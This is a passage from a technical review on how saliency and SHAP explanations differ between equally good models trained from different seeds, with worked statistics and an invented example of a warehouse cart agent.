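Because imitation is a kind of supervised learning, studies of classifiers are the closest comparison. In *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning*, Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2023) measured how much explanations differ between equally good models, and found that the result depends partly on the measure of agreement. Apicella and colleagues later separated the effects that a seed usually combines. In one pool of 100 networks they varied only the initial weights, in another only the order of the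 training examples, and in a third only dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. They then compared saliency for pairs of near-best networks that gave the same answer to the same input, counting how many of the most relevant features each pair shared.

On tables of measurements, such as acoustic features of spoken letters, networks with different initial weights generally shared fewer top features than networks that differed only in data order or dropout. Varying everything at once gave results similar to varying the initial weights alone. On images, which of these varied made much less difference. If the taxi networks resemble the networks trained on tables, their initial weights may explain most of the variation in their rankings. Apicella and colleagues caution that low overlap isn't conclusive evidence that two networks work differently inside.

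### Explaining driving scenes

Explanations can differ far more than they did for the taxi. In *Rashomon in the Streets*, Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict what a car does in real traffic, such as steering left while driving slowly. They used 2,131 short scenes, described by the relations between objects, such as how far apart they are and how they move. One type of model combined many decision trees and used pairs of objects, and the other was a graph neural network, which processes the whole scene. The researchers kept the models that scored at least 95% of the best score for their type, which were all 100 tree models and 32 of the 116 graph networks.

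For each scene, they ranked the features with SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among its inputs, and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which is 1 if all the models give the same ranking and close to 0 if the rankings are unrelated. W averaged 0.32 for the tree models and 0.07 for the graph networks. W is slightly higher when fewer models are compared. For m models with random rankings, it averages 1/m, or about 0.03 for 32 models. The equivalent average rank correlation between pairs of models is 0.31 for the tree models and only 0.04 for the graph networks.

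The 21 taxi policies have a W of 0.95, but comparing them with the driving models isn't fair. Each taxi policy has a single ranking of ten inputs, averaged over all states, while each driving model has a separate ranking of more than 40 features for every scene. The driving models also didn't have to give the same predictions, so two of them could predict that different objects caused the car's action in the same scene, and their explanations would then be of different predictions.

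Spieker and colleagues partly controlled for this by looking only at models that identified the object a human had labelled as relevant. W rose to 0.40 for the tree models and 0.14 for the graph networks. The rise for the graph networks may not be real, because fewer models were compared. With only five correct models in a scene, random rankings would give a W of about 0.2. With only one, W is always 1, which is also the highest value they report for correct graph networks.

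They also used Fleiss' kappa to measure agreement on which features were among the k most influential. Kappa is (P_o − P_e)/(1 − P_e), where P_o is the observed agreement and P_e the agreement expected by chance. The correct graph networks agreed less with one another than the full set of graph networks did. The tree models had a kappa of 0.6 to 0.9 for the most influential features, which the researchers find reassuring. But they cite a version of kappa that sets P_e to 0.5 when there are two categories, here "important" and "not important". If two models' top features were chosen at random from 42, the models would still agree that at least 40 features are unimportant, which gives a kappa of about 0.9. For the top five, random choices would give about 0.6. If the researchers used that version, values in this range could arise without any real agreement.

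Some of the disagreement may arise because a car can have two good reasons to stop, such as a pedestrian on the crossing and a ball rolling into the road. Models that use either one would be right. Spieker and colleagues can't tell whether the models disagree for this reason or because they rely on accidental patterns in the data. They suggest removing the objects that a model identified as relevant and testing how its predictions change.

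## How much of the difference comes from the measuring method?

A saliency map depends on the method that produced it as well as on the agent. If the method is noisy, two agents that work in the same way can have different maps. Agents that work differently can also have similar maps if the method mostly traces the outlines of objects, because both agents receive the same image.

A simple model shows how these errors affect a comparison. Suppose that the map of copy i is the sum of three unrelated parts:

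map_i = E + L_i + N_i

E depends only on the image and is the same for every network. L_i comes from what the copy has learned, and N_i is noise that changes each time someone makes the map. If V_E, V_L and V_N are the variances of these parts, the correlation between the maps of two copies is

r_copies = (V_E + ρ·V_L) / (V_E + V_L + V_N)

where ρ is the correlation between the learned parts, which is what we want to know. With variances of 8, 1 and 1, two copies that have learned nothing in common (ρ = 0) still have a correlation of 0.8. With variances of 0, 1 and 1, two copies that have learned exactly the same thing (ρ = 1) have a correlation of only 0.5.

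Two extra comparisons make it possible to recover ρ. Comparing a copy's map with the map of the same network after its weights have become random gives r_random = V_E / (V_E + V_L + V_N). Making the same copy's map twice gives r_repeat = (V_E + V_L) / (V_E + V_L + V_N). Then

ρ = (r_copies − r_random) / (r_repeat − r_random)

Real maps don't divide so neatly, but the formula shows why a correlation between copies means little without these two reference values.

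### Maps that survive random weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) developed the comparison with random weights in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input. At each stage they made a new saliency map and compared it with the original. By the last stage the network had lost everything it had learned, so a map that depended on learning should have changed a lot.

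Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test. Guided Backprop, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. The maps from these two methods barely changed in any of the networks or datasets, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which marks outlines in an image without using a trained network.

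For two other methods, the result depended on how the researchers compared the maps. Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, and integrated gradients does something similar over a series of scaled images. Both kinds of map still showed the shape of a bird in a photograph when the network's weights were random. The maps still resembled the originals if the researchers ignored the sign of each pixel's score, but if they kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to about zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers.

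In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on images with shuffled labels. The networks could only memorise the labels, so they did no better than chance on new images. Their gradient maps differed substantially from those of normally trained networks, but Guided Backprop still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, even though the digit's shape had nothing to do with its label.

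If a method produces nearly the same map for a trained network and a random one, agreement between two trained copies is no evidence that they learned the same thing. The average correlation between Guo's copies of Atari agents was 0.924, but r_random is unknown. The blur method always produces the same map for a given agent and frame, so r_repeat is 1. The formula would therefore give ρ = 0.91 if r_random were 0.2, but only 0.62 if it were 0.8.

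The tests used image classifiers, so they don't settle how well layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works on agents. Adebayo's group cites a proof that one version of LRP is equivalent to gradient × input in certain simple networks, but Beylier and colleagues used a different version for their Atari agents. Their profiles also can't consist only of outlines. They scored all agents on the same frames, and the bricks in Breakout received 20% of the attention for some algorithms and 60% for others. A map that depended only on the image would have given every algorithm the same percentage. The image could still account for part of the similarity between copies trained by the same algorithm.

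### Changing the game to test a map

Even a saliency map that depends on learning can lead to wrong conclusions about an agent's strategy. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, searched 90 papers and found 46 claims about reinforcement-learning agents that used saliency maps as evidence. Only three of those claims also had more direct experimental evidence.

The researchers then tested three such claims on A2C agents with three saliency methods. They used Toybox, a version of the Atari games with an editable game state. Moving an object in the game's state creates an ordinary-looking frame, unlike blurring part of a frame, which creates an image that the game would never produce.

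The first claim was that a Breakout agent learns to aim the ball at tunnels through the wall of bricks. The tunnel often has high saliency, so if the agent recognises tunnels, the saliency should move with the tunnel. But the saliency weakened when the researchers shifted the bricks left and strengthened when they shifted them right. Mirroring the whole scene didn't mirror the saliency either. The saliency therefore depended on where the tunnel was, so the claim that the agent aims at tunnels in general failed.

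The second claim came from Amidar, a game in which the player covers a network of paths while avoiding enemies. The displayed score was often as salient as the player's figure, which suggested that the agent used the score to guide its route. The researchers changed the display in four ways: resetting it every few steps, showing random numbers, freezing it and making it count down. Some of these changes made the agent play worse, especially those that put the numbers out of order, but the score's saliency stayed much the same under all four. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in saliency ranged from 0.04 to 0.27 and was significant for only one of the four changes. The saliency map correctly showed that the score mattered, but not which changes would disrupt the agent.

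The third claim was that an Amidar agent notices enemies when they come close. Atrey's group found no substantial relation between an enemy's distance and its saliency in 1,000 frames of ordinary play, and none when they moved the enemies, so they rejected the claim. The result is less clear for one of the five enemies, whose saliency increased as it came closer in ordinary play (r = −0.28). When the researchers moved this enemy, the slope was similar (−0.011 compared with −0.008) but much less certain (p = 0.75), so that test could not rule out a small effect.

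These tests don't compare copies, but the Amidar result resembles one from the custom Pong game, where copies with similar attention profiles responded differently to the score display. In both cases, saliency on an object doesn't show how an agent uses the object.

A saliency method can also disturb the agent it measures. In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) trained agents to control simulated robot arms from camera images. When they blurred parts of the image to make saliency maps, some agents sometimes mistook the blurred area for the target. They reduced the problem by replacing the blur with a patch from an average frame. If only one of two agents trained from different seeds mistakes blur for the target, their maps will differ even in areas that neither agent uses when the image is normal.

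### Replacing LRP with other methods

One way to check for such errors is to repeat an analysis with a different method, as Beylier and colleagues did with gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring. For Breakout and Space Invaders, they trained five agents per algorithm for each method.

With every method, the algorithms remained separated, and DQN and QR-DQN agents strongly favoured the bricks in Breakout. Agents in the custom Pong game also favoured the ball we would expect from the reward, although this preference was clearest with LRP.

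The sizes of the shares were less consistent. SmoothGrad gave the bricks a larger share for A2C and PPO agents than the other three methods did. These agents played just as well when the bricks changed colour, so the larger share probably doesn't mean they relied more on the bricks. The researchers suggest that noisy saliency from the ball or the score display spread into the area of the bricks, and that SmoothGrad's averaging amplified it. Two studies of identical A2C agents could therefore report different attention to the bricks just because one used SmoothGrad and the other LRP.

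Something similar may have happened in Pong, where the three alternative methods assigned more saliency to the agent's displayed score than LRP did. The score is near the top wall, so when the paddle is also near that wall, some of the paddle's saliency may be assigned to the score.

Small amounts of spillover can have a large effect because these three methods put more than 60% of the saliency on the background. Suppose the ball gets 20% of the total, the paddle 10% and the score 5%. Excluding the background, the score's share is 5/35, or 14%. If three percentage points spread from the background to the score, its share rises to 8/38, or 21%.

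LRP put more of its relevance on the objects, which the researchers take as support for using it as their main method. But an edge detector would also highlight the objects in a game with a plain background. A sharp map is easier to summarise but not necessarily more accurate. The DQN agents' performance collapsed when the bricks changed colour, which is better evidence that LRP had identified something they relied on.

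The replication was less successful for the simulated arm. Because training took several days, the researchers repeated only the comparison of moving and fixed buttons, using only gradients. The result was inconclusive (p > 0.01), but the LRP result had been just below the 0.01 threshold, at p = 0.009. Without the exact p-value for the gradient method, we can't tell whether the two methods really disagreed or gave similar results on opposite sides of the threshold.

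All of these checks compare groups of agents. It would also be useful to check whether two individual copies that are far apart according to LRP are also far apart according to the gradient.

### Separating the sources in supervised learning

In supervised learning, researchers can train every model on the same examples, then test whether explanations vary because the models differ or because the explanation method is unstable.

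Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed (2021), in *Agree to Disagree*, trained networks with the same architecture but different seeds, orders of training examples and dropout rates. To compare two networks a and b, they made explanations for the same images and trained a simple classifier to tell which network each explanation came from. If the classifier's accuracy is M, the separability of the two sets of explanations is

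S = 2·|M − 0.5|

The consistency of an architecture is 1 minus the average separability over all pairs. It is 1 if the classifier can only guess (M = 0.5) and 0 if the classifier is always right. For two of the networks, M was 0.975, which gives a separability of 0.95 and a consistency of 0.05.

The table shows the overall results for explanations made with SHAP.

| Model | Images | Accuracy on the task | Consistency |
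|---|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | handwritten digits | 94% | 0.94 |
| Fully connected network | handwritten digits | 98% | 0.07 |
| Two-layer convolutional network | handwritten digits | 99% | 0.07 |
| ResNet18 | handwritten digits | 99% | 0.00 |
| Ensemble of ten ResNets | handwritten digits | 99% | 0.22 |
| DenseNet-121 | chest X-rays | 76% | 0.33 |

The support vector machine, an older type of classifier, serves as a control. Its training problem has a single best solution, so changing the seed should make almost no difference to the model. Its SHAP explanations were 94% consistent on the digits, which suggests that most of the inconsistency in the other rows comes from the networks. The networks' consistency on the same digits was between 0 and 22%. The paper's abstract compares the 94% with 33% for networks, but the 33% is for X-rays.

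The control doesn't completely rule out noise from SHAP, because networks might be harder for SHAP to explain than support vector machines. Watson and colleagues also compared some networks with themselves, but the SHAP values were identical, so this comparison doesn't measure how much the values would vary if SHAP drew new random samples.

Two networks can have a consistency of 0 even when they rely on the same pixels to almost the same degree. If one network always gave a certain pixel a score of 0.010 and the other always gave it 0.012, the classifier could separate their explanations perfectly. Random noise with the same distribution in both sets of explanations wouldn't help the classifier. The measure therefore detects systematic differences but doesn't show how large they are.

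Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, measured the size of the differences more directly. They took CamemBERT, a language model already trained on French text, and trained it 200 times to distinguish news articles from opinion pieces, using the same 8,000 articles but different seeds. Each run started from the same pretrained model, so the seed affected only the starting weights of the new output layers, the order of the articles and which neurons dropout switched off.

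The models' accuracy ranged from 93.1% to 96.6%. The researchers selected the 100 models with the most similar accuracy, between 95.0% and 95.7%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. They then used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to score each word in two short news texts that these models classified in the same way. The correlation between different models' scores was 0.13 for one text (95% confidence interval roughly 0.04 to 0.21) and 0.38 for the other (roughly 0.31 to 0.45).

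Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) doesn't use random sampling, so variation between runs of the method can't explain these differences. In one example, models from two seeds relied mainly on punctuation and conjunctions, while a third relied on nouns such as "parties" and "government". A simpler model based on 19 linguistic features gave identical explanations every time, but it was only 88.9% accurate.

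These correlations are far below the 0.924 for Atari agents, but the two results aren't directly comparable. Atari maps contain large areas with almost no saliency, which raise the correlation, whereas every position in a text contains a word or punctuation mark. Two texts are also too few to estimate typical agreement, especially when their results differ so much.

### Two seeds instead of one

Some explanation methods use random sampling. SHAP, for example, estimates how much a feature contributes by comparing the model's predictions with and without it. It fills in missing features with values from a sample of other cases, and a different sample can give a different explanation for the same model and prediction.

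Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, therefore used separate seeds for the model and the explainer. First they varied the model's seed while keeping the explainer's settings fixed. Then they kept the trained model fixed and varied the explainer's seed, which selects the sample of other cases. They used samples of 100 cases, which is common in practice, and five runs for each source. Four datasets of tabular data gave these results:

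| Dataset | Cases | Features | Larger source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | usually the model |
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | usually the model |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | the explainer |
| ACS Income | 45,960 | 8 | the explainer |

A likely reason is that models trained on more data are more alike, so the explainer's sampling accounts for more of the disagreement.

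The separation isn't complete, because SHAP can also sample which combinations of features to test, and the explainer's seed doesn't fully control this. With ten features or fewer, the main version of SHAP in the study could test all combinations (at most 1,024). German Credit has 65,536 combinations, so some of the disagreement attributed to the model there could be sampling noise.

The choice of measure mattered too. Hwang and colleagues compared the disagreement between runs with reference levels from randomly generated explanations. Disagreement measured by Euclidean distance almost never exceeded the reference level. But for one type of neural network, disagreement about the three highest-ranked features exceeded it in 24% to 49% of comparisons, depending on the dataset. Small changes can reorder features that have similar scores.

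Making explanations more repeatable didn't necessarily make them more accurate, because a stable method can repeat the same distortion every time. Replacing the random sample with 100 representative cases chosen by clustering greatly reduced the variation between runs. But for a decision tree trained on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the top three features differed from those in an explanation based on all the training data by more than the reference level in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random samples.

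### The same test for agents

A similar design for reinforcement learning would start with copies that have finished training. A researcher would choose several sets of frames and make an attention profile for every copy on every set. For methods that sample, such as SmoothGrad and SHAP, the researcher would also repeat each explanation with different explainer seeds. LRP, gradients and blurring give the same result each time, so their repeats would have to use different frames, or the same frames with slight noise added.

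Suppose copy A has 60% of its attention on the ball in the first set of frames and 66% in the second, while copy B has 70% and 76%. Both rise by six points, but B stays ten points above A, so the difference appears to come from the copies themselves. If B instead had 70% and 62%, it would be above A in the first set but below it in the second, and we couldn't attribute the difference to the copies. Scoring networks with random weights on the same frames would show how much of any agreement comes from the images alone.

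None of the studies discussed so far has applied this whole design to reinforcement-learning agents. Beylier and colleagues come closest, because they scored all copies on the same frames and also tested how sensitive a single agent's profile was to their choices. They varied the number of frames for one agent per algorithm and game, and added random errors to the object labels for one agent that parked a remote-controlled car. The profile was most sensitive to missing objects when the labels were coarse, and to mislabeled objects when they were very fine.

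These tests show how much one agent's profile can change, but the researchers didn't compare that change with the distances between copies. They had already trained 50 Pong agents for each design, so the comparison would have needed more frames and profiles but no more training.

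## What can be concluded from explaining one trained agent?

Often there is only one agent to explain, because training more is expensive or because one particular agent is about to go into use. A researcher who finds that a DQN agent relies on the bricks in Breakout might then make any of these claims:

- This agent relies on the bricks.
- DQN produces agents that rely on the bricks.
- The next version we train will rely on the bricks.

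The claims sound alike but need different evidence. The claim about this agent needs only a faithful test of this agent, and testing copies adds nothing. The claim about DQN covers all the agents that other seeds would have produced, and the researcher has seen only one of them. Predicting the next version is harder still. Even if 90% of copies rely on the bricks, the next one could belong to the other 10%. It may also not be a copy, since people often retrain an agent to change something, and even a larger replay buffer made DQN agents attend more to the bricks.

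### Does an agent have one correct explanation?

The Rashomon effect seems to undermine even the claim about a single agent. Several policies can be equally good, and the random seed determines which one we get. Someone who explained an agent trained from another seed could reach a different but equally justified conclusion. Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023), in *Can we Agree?*, raise this problem for models of tabular data such as medical and credit records. If feature rankings differ between equally good models, it's hard to derive reliable knowledge about the task from any one of them. Even watching agents act may not settle the matter, because the taxi policies drove identically and still had different rankings.

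One reply is that different policies can each have their own correct explanation. In the toy Pong example, copies with w = 0.9 and w = 0.2 earn the same points in ordinary play. "This agent mostly follows the ball" is true of the first and false of the second, without contradiction. Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021) make a similar distinction in *Partial Order in Chaos*. They consider conflicting explanations a problem when the goal is to learn about the process behind the data, not just about one model.

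This reply works only if the question about the agent has a single answer, and "Which input matters most?" often doesn't have one. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (Afifi, 2026) studied policies that plan vehicle routes for 50 customers, subject to constraints such as vehicle capacity and delivery times. Afifi applied three saliency methods to the same policies, then altered the customer each method ranked highest and checked whether the policy's choice changed. On average, the rates at which the choice changed were within two percentage points of one another across the three methods. But for one type of network, the plain gradient put about 60% of the importance on capacity and demand, while integrated gradients favoured delivery times.

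Both methods can be right about the same policy because they measure different things. Gross and colleagues' definition of the Rashomon effect lets the user choose how to measure internal difference. With an intervention test, we can answer a more definite question, such as whether freezing the opponent's paddle will lower this agent's average score by more than five points. Once we specify the change and the test conditions, the answer is a fact about this agent, whatever its copies do. The Rashomon effect is a reason not to assume that the answer also holds for the copies.

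### How many copies would be enough?

Suppose that a share q of training runs would produce an agent that doesn't rely on the bricks. If the runs are independent and the test is reliable, the probability that all n copies do rely on them is (1 − q)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on q is the value at which this probability falls to 5%:

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Copies tested, all in agreement | Upper bound on the share that would differ |
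|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

Even if three out of three copies rely on the bricks, it's still possible that most runs would produce agents that don't.

If one run in 500 produces a rare variant, the probability of missing it in n runs is (1 − 1/500)ⁿ, which drops below 5% at 1,497 runs. The maze experiment found one outlier among 512 agents, but at a rate of one in 500, another batch of 512 would have a 36% chance of containing none. On one graphics processor, training 1,497 of the simplified maze agents would take six weeks, and training as many in the original maze game would take almost seven years.

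If every value of q seemed equally likely before the experiment, the probability that one more run will differ is 1/(n + 2) after n runs have agreed. That is 20% after three runs, 8% after ten and 2% after fifty. These figures are lower than the upper bounds because they average over all possible values of q, weighted by how well each fits the results.

Errors in the test weaken these conclusions. If the test misses a fifth of the agents that differ, the upper bound for ten copies rises from 26% to 32%. False alarms are a bigger problem in the search for rare variants. If the test wrongly flags 1% of ordinary agents, the 1,497 agents would produce about 15 false alarms and only about three real variants, so the researcher would have to retest every flagged agent.

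### Three seeds, two signs

*Why2Speak* illustrates what we can miss by studying a single run. Its policy is Qwen3-8B, a language model that follows a group conversation and writes out its reasoning before deciding at each point whether to speak or stay silent. The experiment therefore measures whether the model's actions depend on this written reasoning, not on parts of an observation.

The researchers first recorded the model's decisions with its full reasoning. Then they cut the reasoning off halfway, which changed 27.7% of the decisions before any reinforcement learning. This number alone is misleading, because interrupting the text also disrupts its format, and without any reasoning the model chooses to speak almost every time. As a control, they replaced all of the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length, which changed 40.3% of the decisions. The dependence gap is the difference,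 0.403 − 0.277 = +0.126. The gap is positive when the shortened reasoning changes fewer decisions than filler does, which means its content must matter, and negative when it changes more.

*Why2Speak* then trained the model with two rewards, using three seeds for each. One depended only on whether the decision was correct, and the other added a bonus when the model decided differently after completing its reasoning than after having it cut short.

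| Reward | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.046 | −0.070 | +0.110 | +0.029 |
| Accuracy with bonus | +0.080 | +0.110 | +0.063 | +0.084 |

A researcher who had run only seed 2 would have concluded that the bonus raised the gap by 0.18, and one who had run only seed 3 would have concluded that it lowered the gap by about 0.05. The gap varied more between seeds than between rewards, so the paper argues that comparisons of rewards should treat each training run as one observation, however many conversations the test includes.

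With only three runs, the 95% confidence interval for the mean gap under the accuracy reward is wide, from about −0.20 to +0.26, assuming the gaps are roughly normally distributed. One negative result in three is compatible with a true share of negative runs anywhere between 1% and 91%. All six runs also started from the same trained model, so we can't tell from them how much the gap would vary if the original training had used another seed.

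The measure could also miss a strong dependence on the end of the text, because the gap measures what the first half contributes. In the original model, a simple classifier applied to the network's internal activations could hardly predict the decision until at least three quarters of the way through the reasoning, but by the end its predictions were almost perfect.

Some of the variation might also come from the measurement. The significance tests in *Why2Speak* account for the choice of conversations, but the paper doesn't report what happens when the same trained model writes new reasoning for those conversations. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) made a similar check while trying to identify the training episodes that had taught a model a certain behaviour. It compared two scores, called direction and magnitude, in three runs with identical settings. Only magnitude beat chance in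 one run, only direction in another, and both in the third. When the researchers generated new text from the model for which only direction had worked, direction's result fell from 0.624 to 0.526, which was no longer distinguishable from chance (0.5).

### Testing the agent that will be used

The most direct way to judge whether a particular agent is fit for use is to run intervention tests on that agent. *STACHE* (2025) describes a method for environments with discrete states. Starting from one situation, a program changes the inputs and checks which action the policy outputs each time. It finds the connected region of situations in which the action stays the same, and the smallest changes that lead to a different action.

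For instance, a taxi might turn left at a junction whatever its fuel level, but go straight if the passenger were one square further north. There, it would rely on the passenger's position and not on the fuel level, at least when only one of them changes. The result is exact because the program queries the policy itself instead of a simplified model of it.

The result also applies only to the situations tested, since the taxi might rely on its fuel level in others. No program can search every possible change to an agent's 28,224 pixel values, so a researcher would have to test a sample of situations. The formula for copies then applies, with situations in place of copies. If the agent passes all 300 of 300 randomly chosen tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 1%, provided that it meets the same kinds of situations in use. After retraining, the researcher has to run the tests again.

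### Reporting how much copies differ

A report that makes a claim about the algorithm should give the results for each trained copy as well as their average. Afifi's routing study, which used four trained copies of each of six designs, shows why this detail matters. Altering the customer with the highest saliency changed the policy's choice in 46% to 52% of steps, compared with 12% to 27% in networks with random weights. The difference is evidence that the explanations capture something about each individual policy.

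Two copies of the same design agreed on the most important customer only about half the time, but they agreed on the most important type of constraint 63% to 99% of the time, depending on the design. An explanation such as "the policy made this choice because of customer 31" may therefore not apply to a retrained copy, whereas "the policy pays most attention to capacity" might. Afifi suggests that many customers have similar scores, so a small difference between copies can change which one ranks first. With only four copies, the upper bound on the share of runs that would differ would be 53% even if all four agreed.

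### Keeping only what good models agree on

Laberge and colleagues propose a stricter rule, to make only statements on which all models with good performance agree. They illustrate it with five small neural networks trained on artificial data with four features. Features 1 and 2 had exactly the same role in the formula that generated the data, feature 3 mattered less, and feature 4 was irrelevant. All five networks were accurate, with typical errors of 0.47 to 0.62 on a quantity whose standard deviation was 4.91.

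In explanations of one prediction, feature 2 was more important than feature 1 for four networks and less important for a fifth. Averaging the explanations would put feature 2 first, although the two features are equally important. The network with the opposite order was the second most accurate of the five. The consensus explanation ranks features 1 and 2 above feature 3 but does not rank them against each other. It omits feature 4 because the explanations differed on whether that feature raised or lowered the prediction.

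For some simpler types of model, Laberge and colleagues can check which explanations hold for every model whose error is within a chosen limit, without training each one. They applied this to models that predict house prices from 15 features. For the cheapest house in the data, which sold for $52,000, the low quality rating and small first floor were among the most important reasons for the low prediction in every model. Having no garage did not lower the prediction in every model. Raising the error limit includes more models, so fewer statements hold for all of them.

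Their work offers no such exact method for neural networks, so a researcher would have to train copies and look for agreement among them. The explanation then depends on the number of copies. A statement that holds for 90% of copies has a 73% chance of holding for all of them when three are compared, a 35% chance with ten and only a 0.5% chance with fifty. A consensus explanation is therefore hard to interpret without the number of copies.

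More training data may not make the copies agree. Poiret and colleagues found that explanations varied a lot between models trained on fewer than 128 examples and became more similar with more data, but those were models of tabular data. More data can help an agent choose between two cues only if it includes cases in which the cues differ. Another million games of ordinary Pong would contain very few frames in which the opponent's paddle is far from the ball's height.

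A consensus explanation can also leave out what matters most about a particular agent. If some Pong copies have w = 0.9 and others have w = 0.2, it can't show whether the ball or the opponent's paddle matters more. That omission is appropriate in a claim about the algorithm, but someone about to use a copy with w = 0.2 needs to know that it will miss the ball if the opponent's paddle freezes.

### Training copies to behave alike

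Another option is to change the training so that copies differ less. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues, 2026) starts from agents that estimate the future reward Q(s, a) of each action a in situation s. Such an agent can choose its actions with probabilities proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/α), where a higher temperature α makes the choice more random.

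Suppose one copy estimates rewards of 1 and 0 for two actions, while another estimates 0 and 1. At α = 0.1, they almost always choose opposite actions. At α = 1, the first copy chooses the first action 73% of the time and the second copy chooses it 27% of the time. At α = 10, these percentages are 52% and 48%. Hussing and colleagues prove a bound on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the copies' action probabilities, which measures how different the two distributions are and is zero when they are identical. If α is at least the largest difference between the copies' estimates divided by a constant κ, the divergence is at most 2κ.

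A training run can't use estimates from other runs, so QED trains two estimators within each run and uses the disagreement between them as a substitute. The temperature is high while the estimators disagree and falls as they converge, so that the agent's choices can become less random.

The researchers tested QED with two base algorithms on 18 tasks with simulated bodies, using ten seeds. The divergence between copies fell by a factor of about 100. At the strongest settings, QED reduced the return by about 5% with one base algorithm and by more than 10% with the other. In a running task, three ordinary copies set off in three different ways, whereas three copies trained with QED all started with a wide jump. The distance between the copies' actions also fell, so the similarity wasn't just a result of more random choices.

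But Hussing and colleagues compared action probabilities, actions and returns, not reliance on inputs. They used no saliency maps or tests that separate one cue from another. As with the taxi policies, similar behaviour alone doesn't show that copies rely on the same inputs. QED might still make reliance more similar, because copies that behave alike collect similar training data. Giving the copies a choice between two colours, as in the maze experiments, could test this.

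Even if the copies were more consistent, they could all rely on the wrong input. If every copy followed the opponent's paddle in Pong, comparing them would not reveal that another solution existed.

### A report on one agent

An invented example shows how a report could separate the three claims. A company trains 20 copies of an agent to drive a cart through a simulated warehouse. At every crossing, a light turns green as a barrier lifts, so each copy could learn to follow either one. Eighteen copies learn the task, and the company picks one of them at random for use. It then tests all 18 at crossings where the light and the barrier give conflicting signals, with 400 trials per copy in each test.

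| Measurement | Chosen agent | 16 other copies | One other copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives on when the barrier is down and the light is green | 1.5% | under 4% | 93% |
| Drives on when the barrier is up and the light is red | 98% | over 95% | 5% |
| Share of LRP relevance on the barrier | 58% | 41% to 66% | 49% |

The company can state that the chosen agent relies on the barrier at simulated crossings like these. The agent drove on at a lowered barrier in 6 of 400 trials (95% confidence interval 0.6% to 3.2%). It also drove on at a red light when the barrier was up, so it doesn't simply stop whenever a crossing looks unfamiliar. The relevance of 58% adds little evidence, because the copy that follows the light has a relevance in the same range as the other copies.

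The company can report, as a finding about the algorithm, that 17 of 18 successful copies relied on the barrier. The 95% confidence interval for the share of successful copies that don't rely on it is 0.1% to 27%. The company should also report the two failed runs, because this estimate doesn't cover them.

If the company retrains with the same code, settings and simulator, the next successful agent will probably rely on the barrier too, but the results don't rule out a 27% chance that it won't. If the company changes the simulator, for example by adding broken lights, the 18 copies no longer provide a reliable estimate of that chance. In both cases, the company should run the 800 trials on the new agent before using it.

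The tests don't show that the cart will stop at a real barrier, which may look different from the simulated one. They also don't show that the chosen agent ignores the light, which could still affect how early it brakes.
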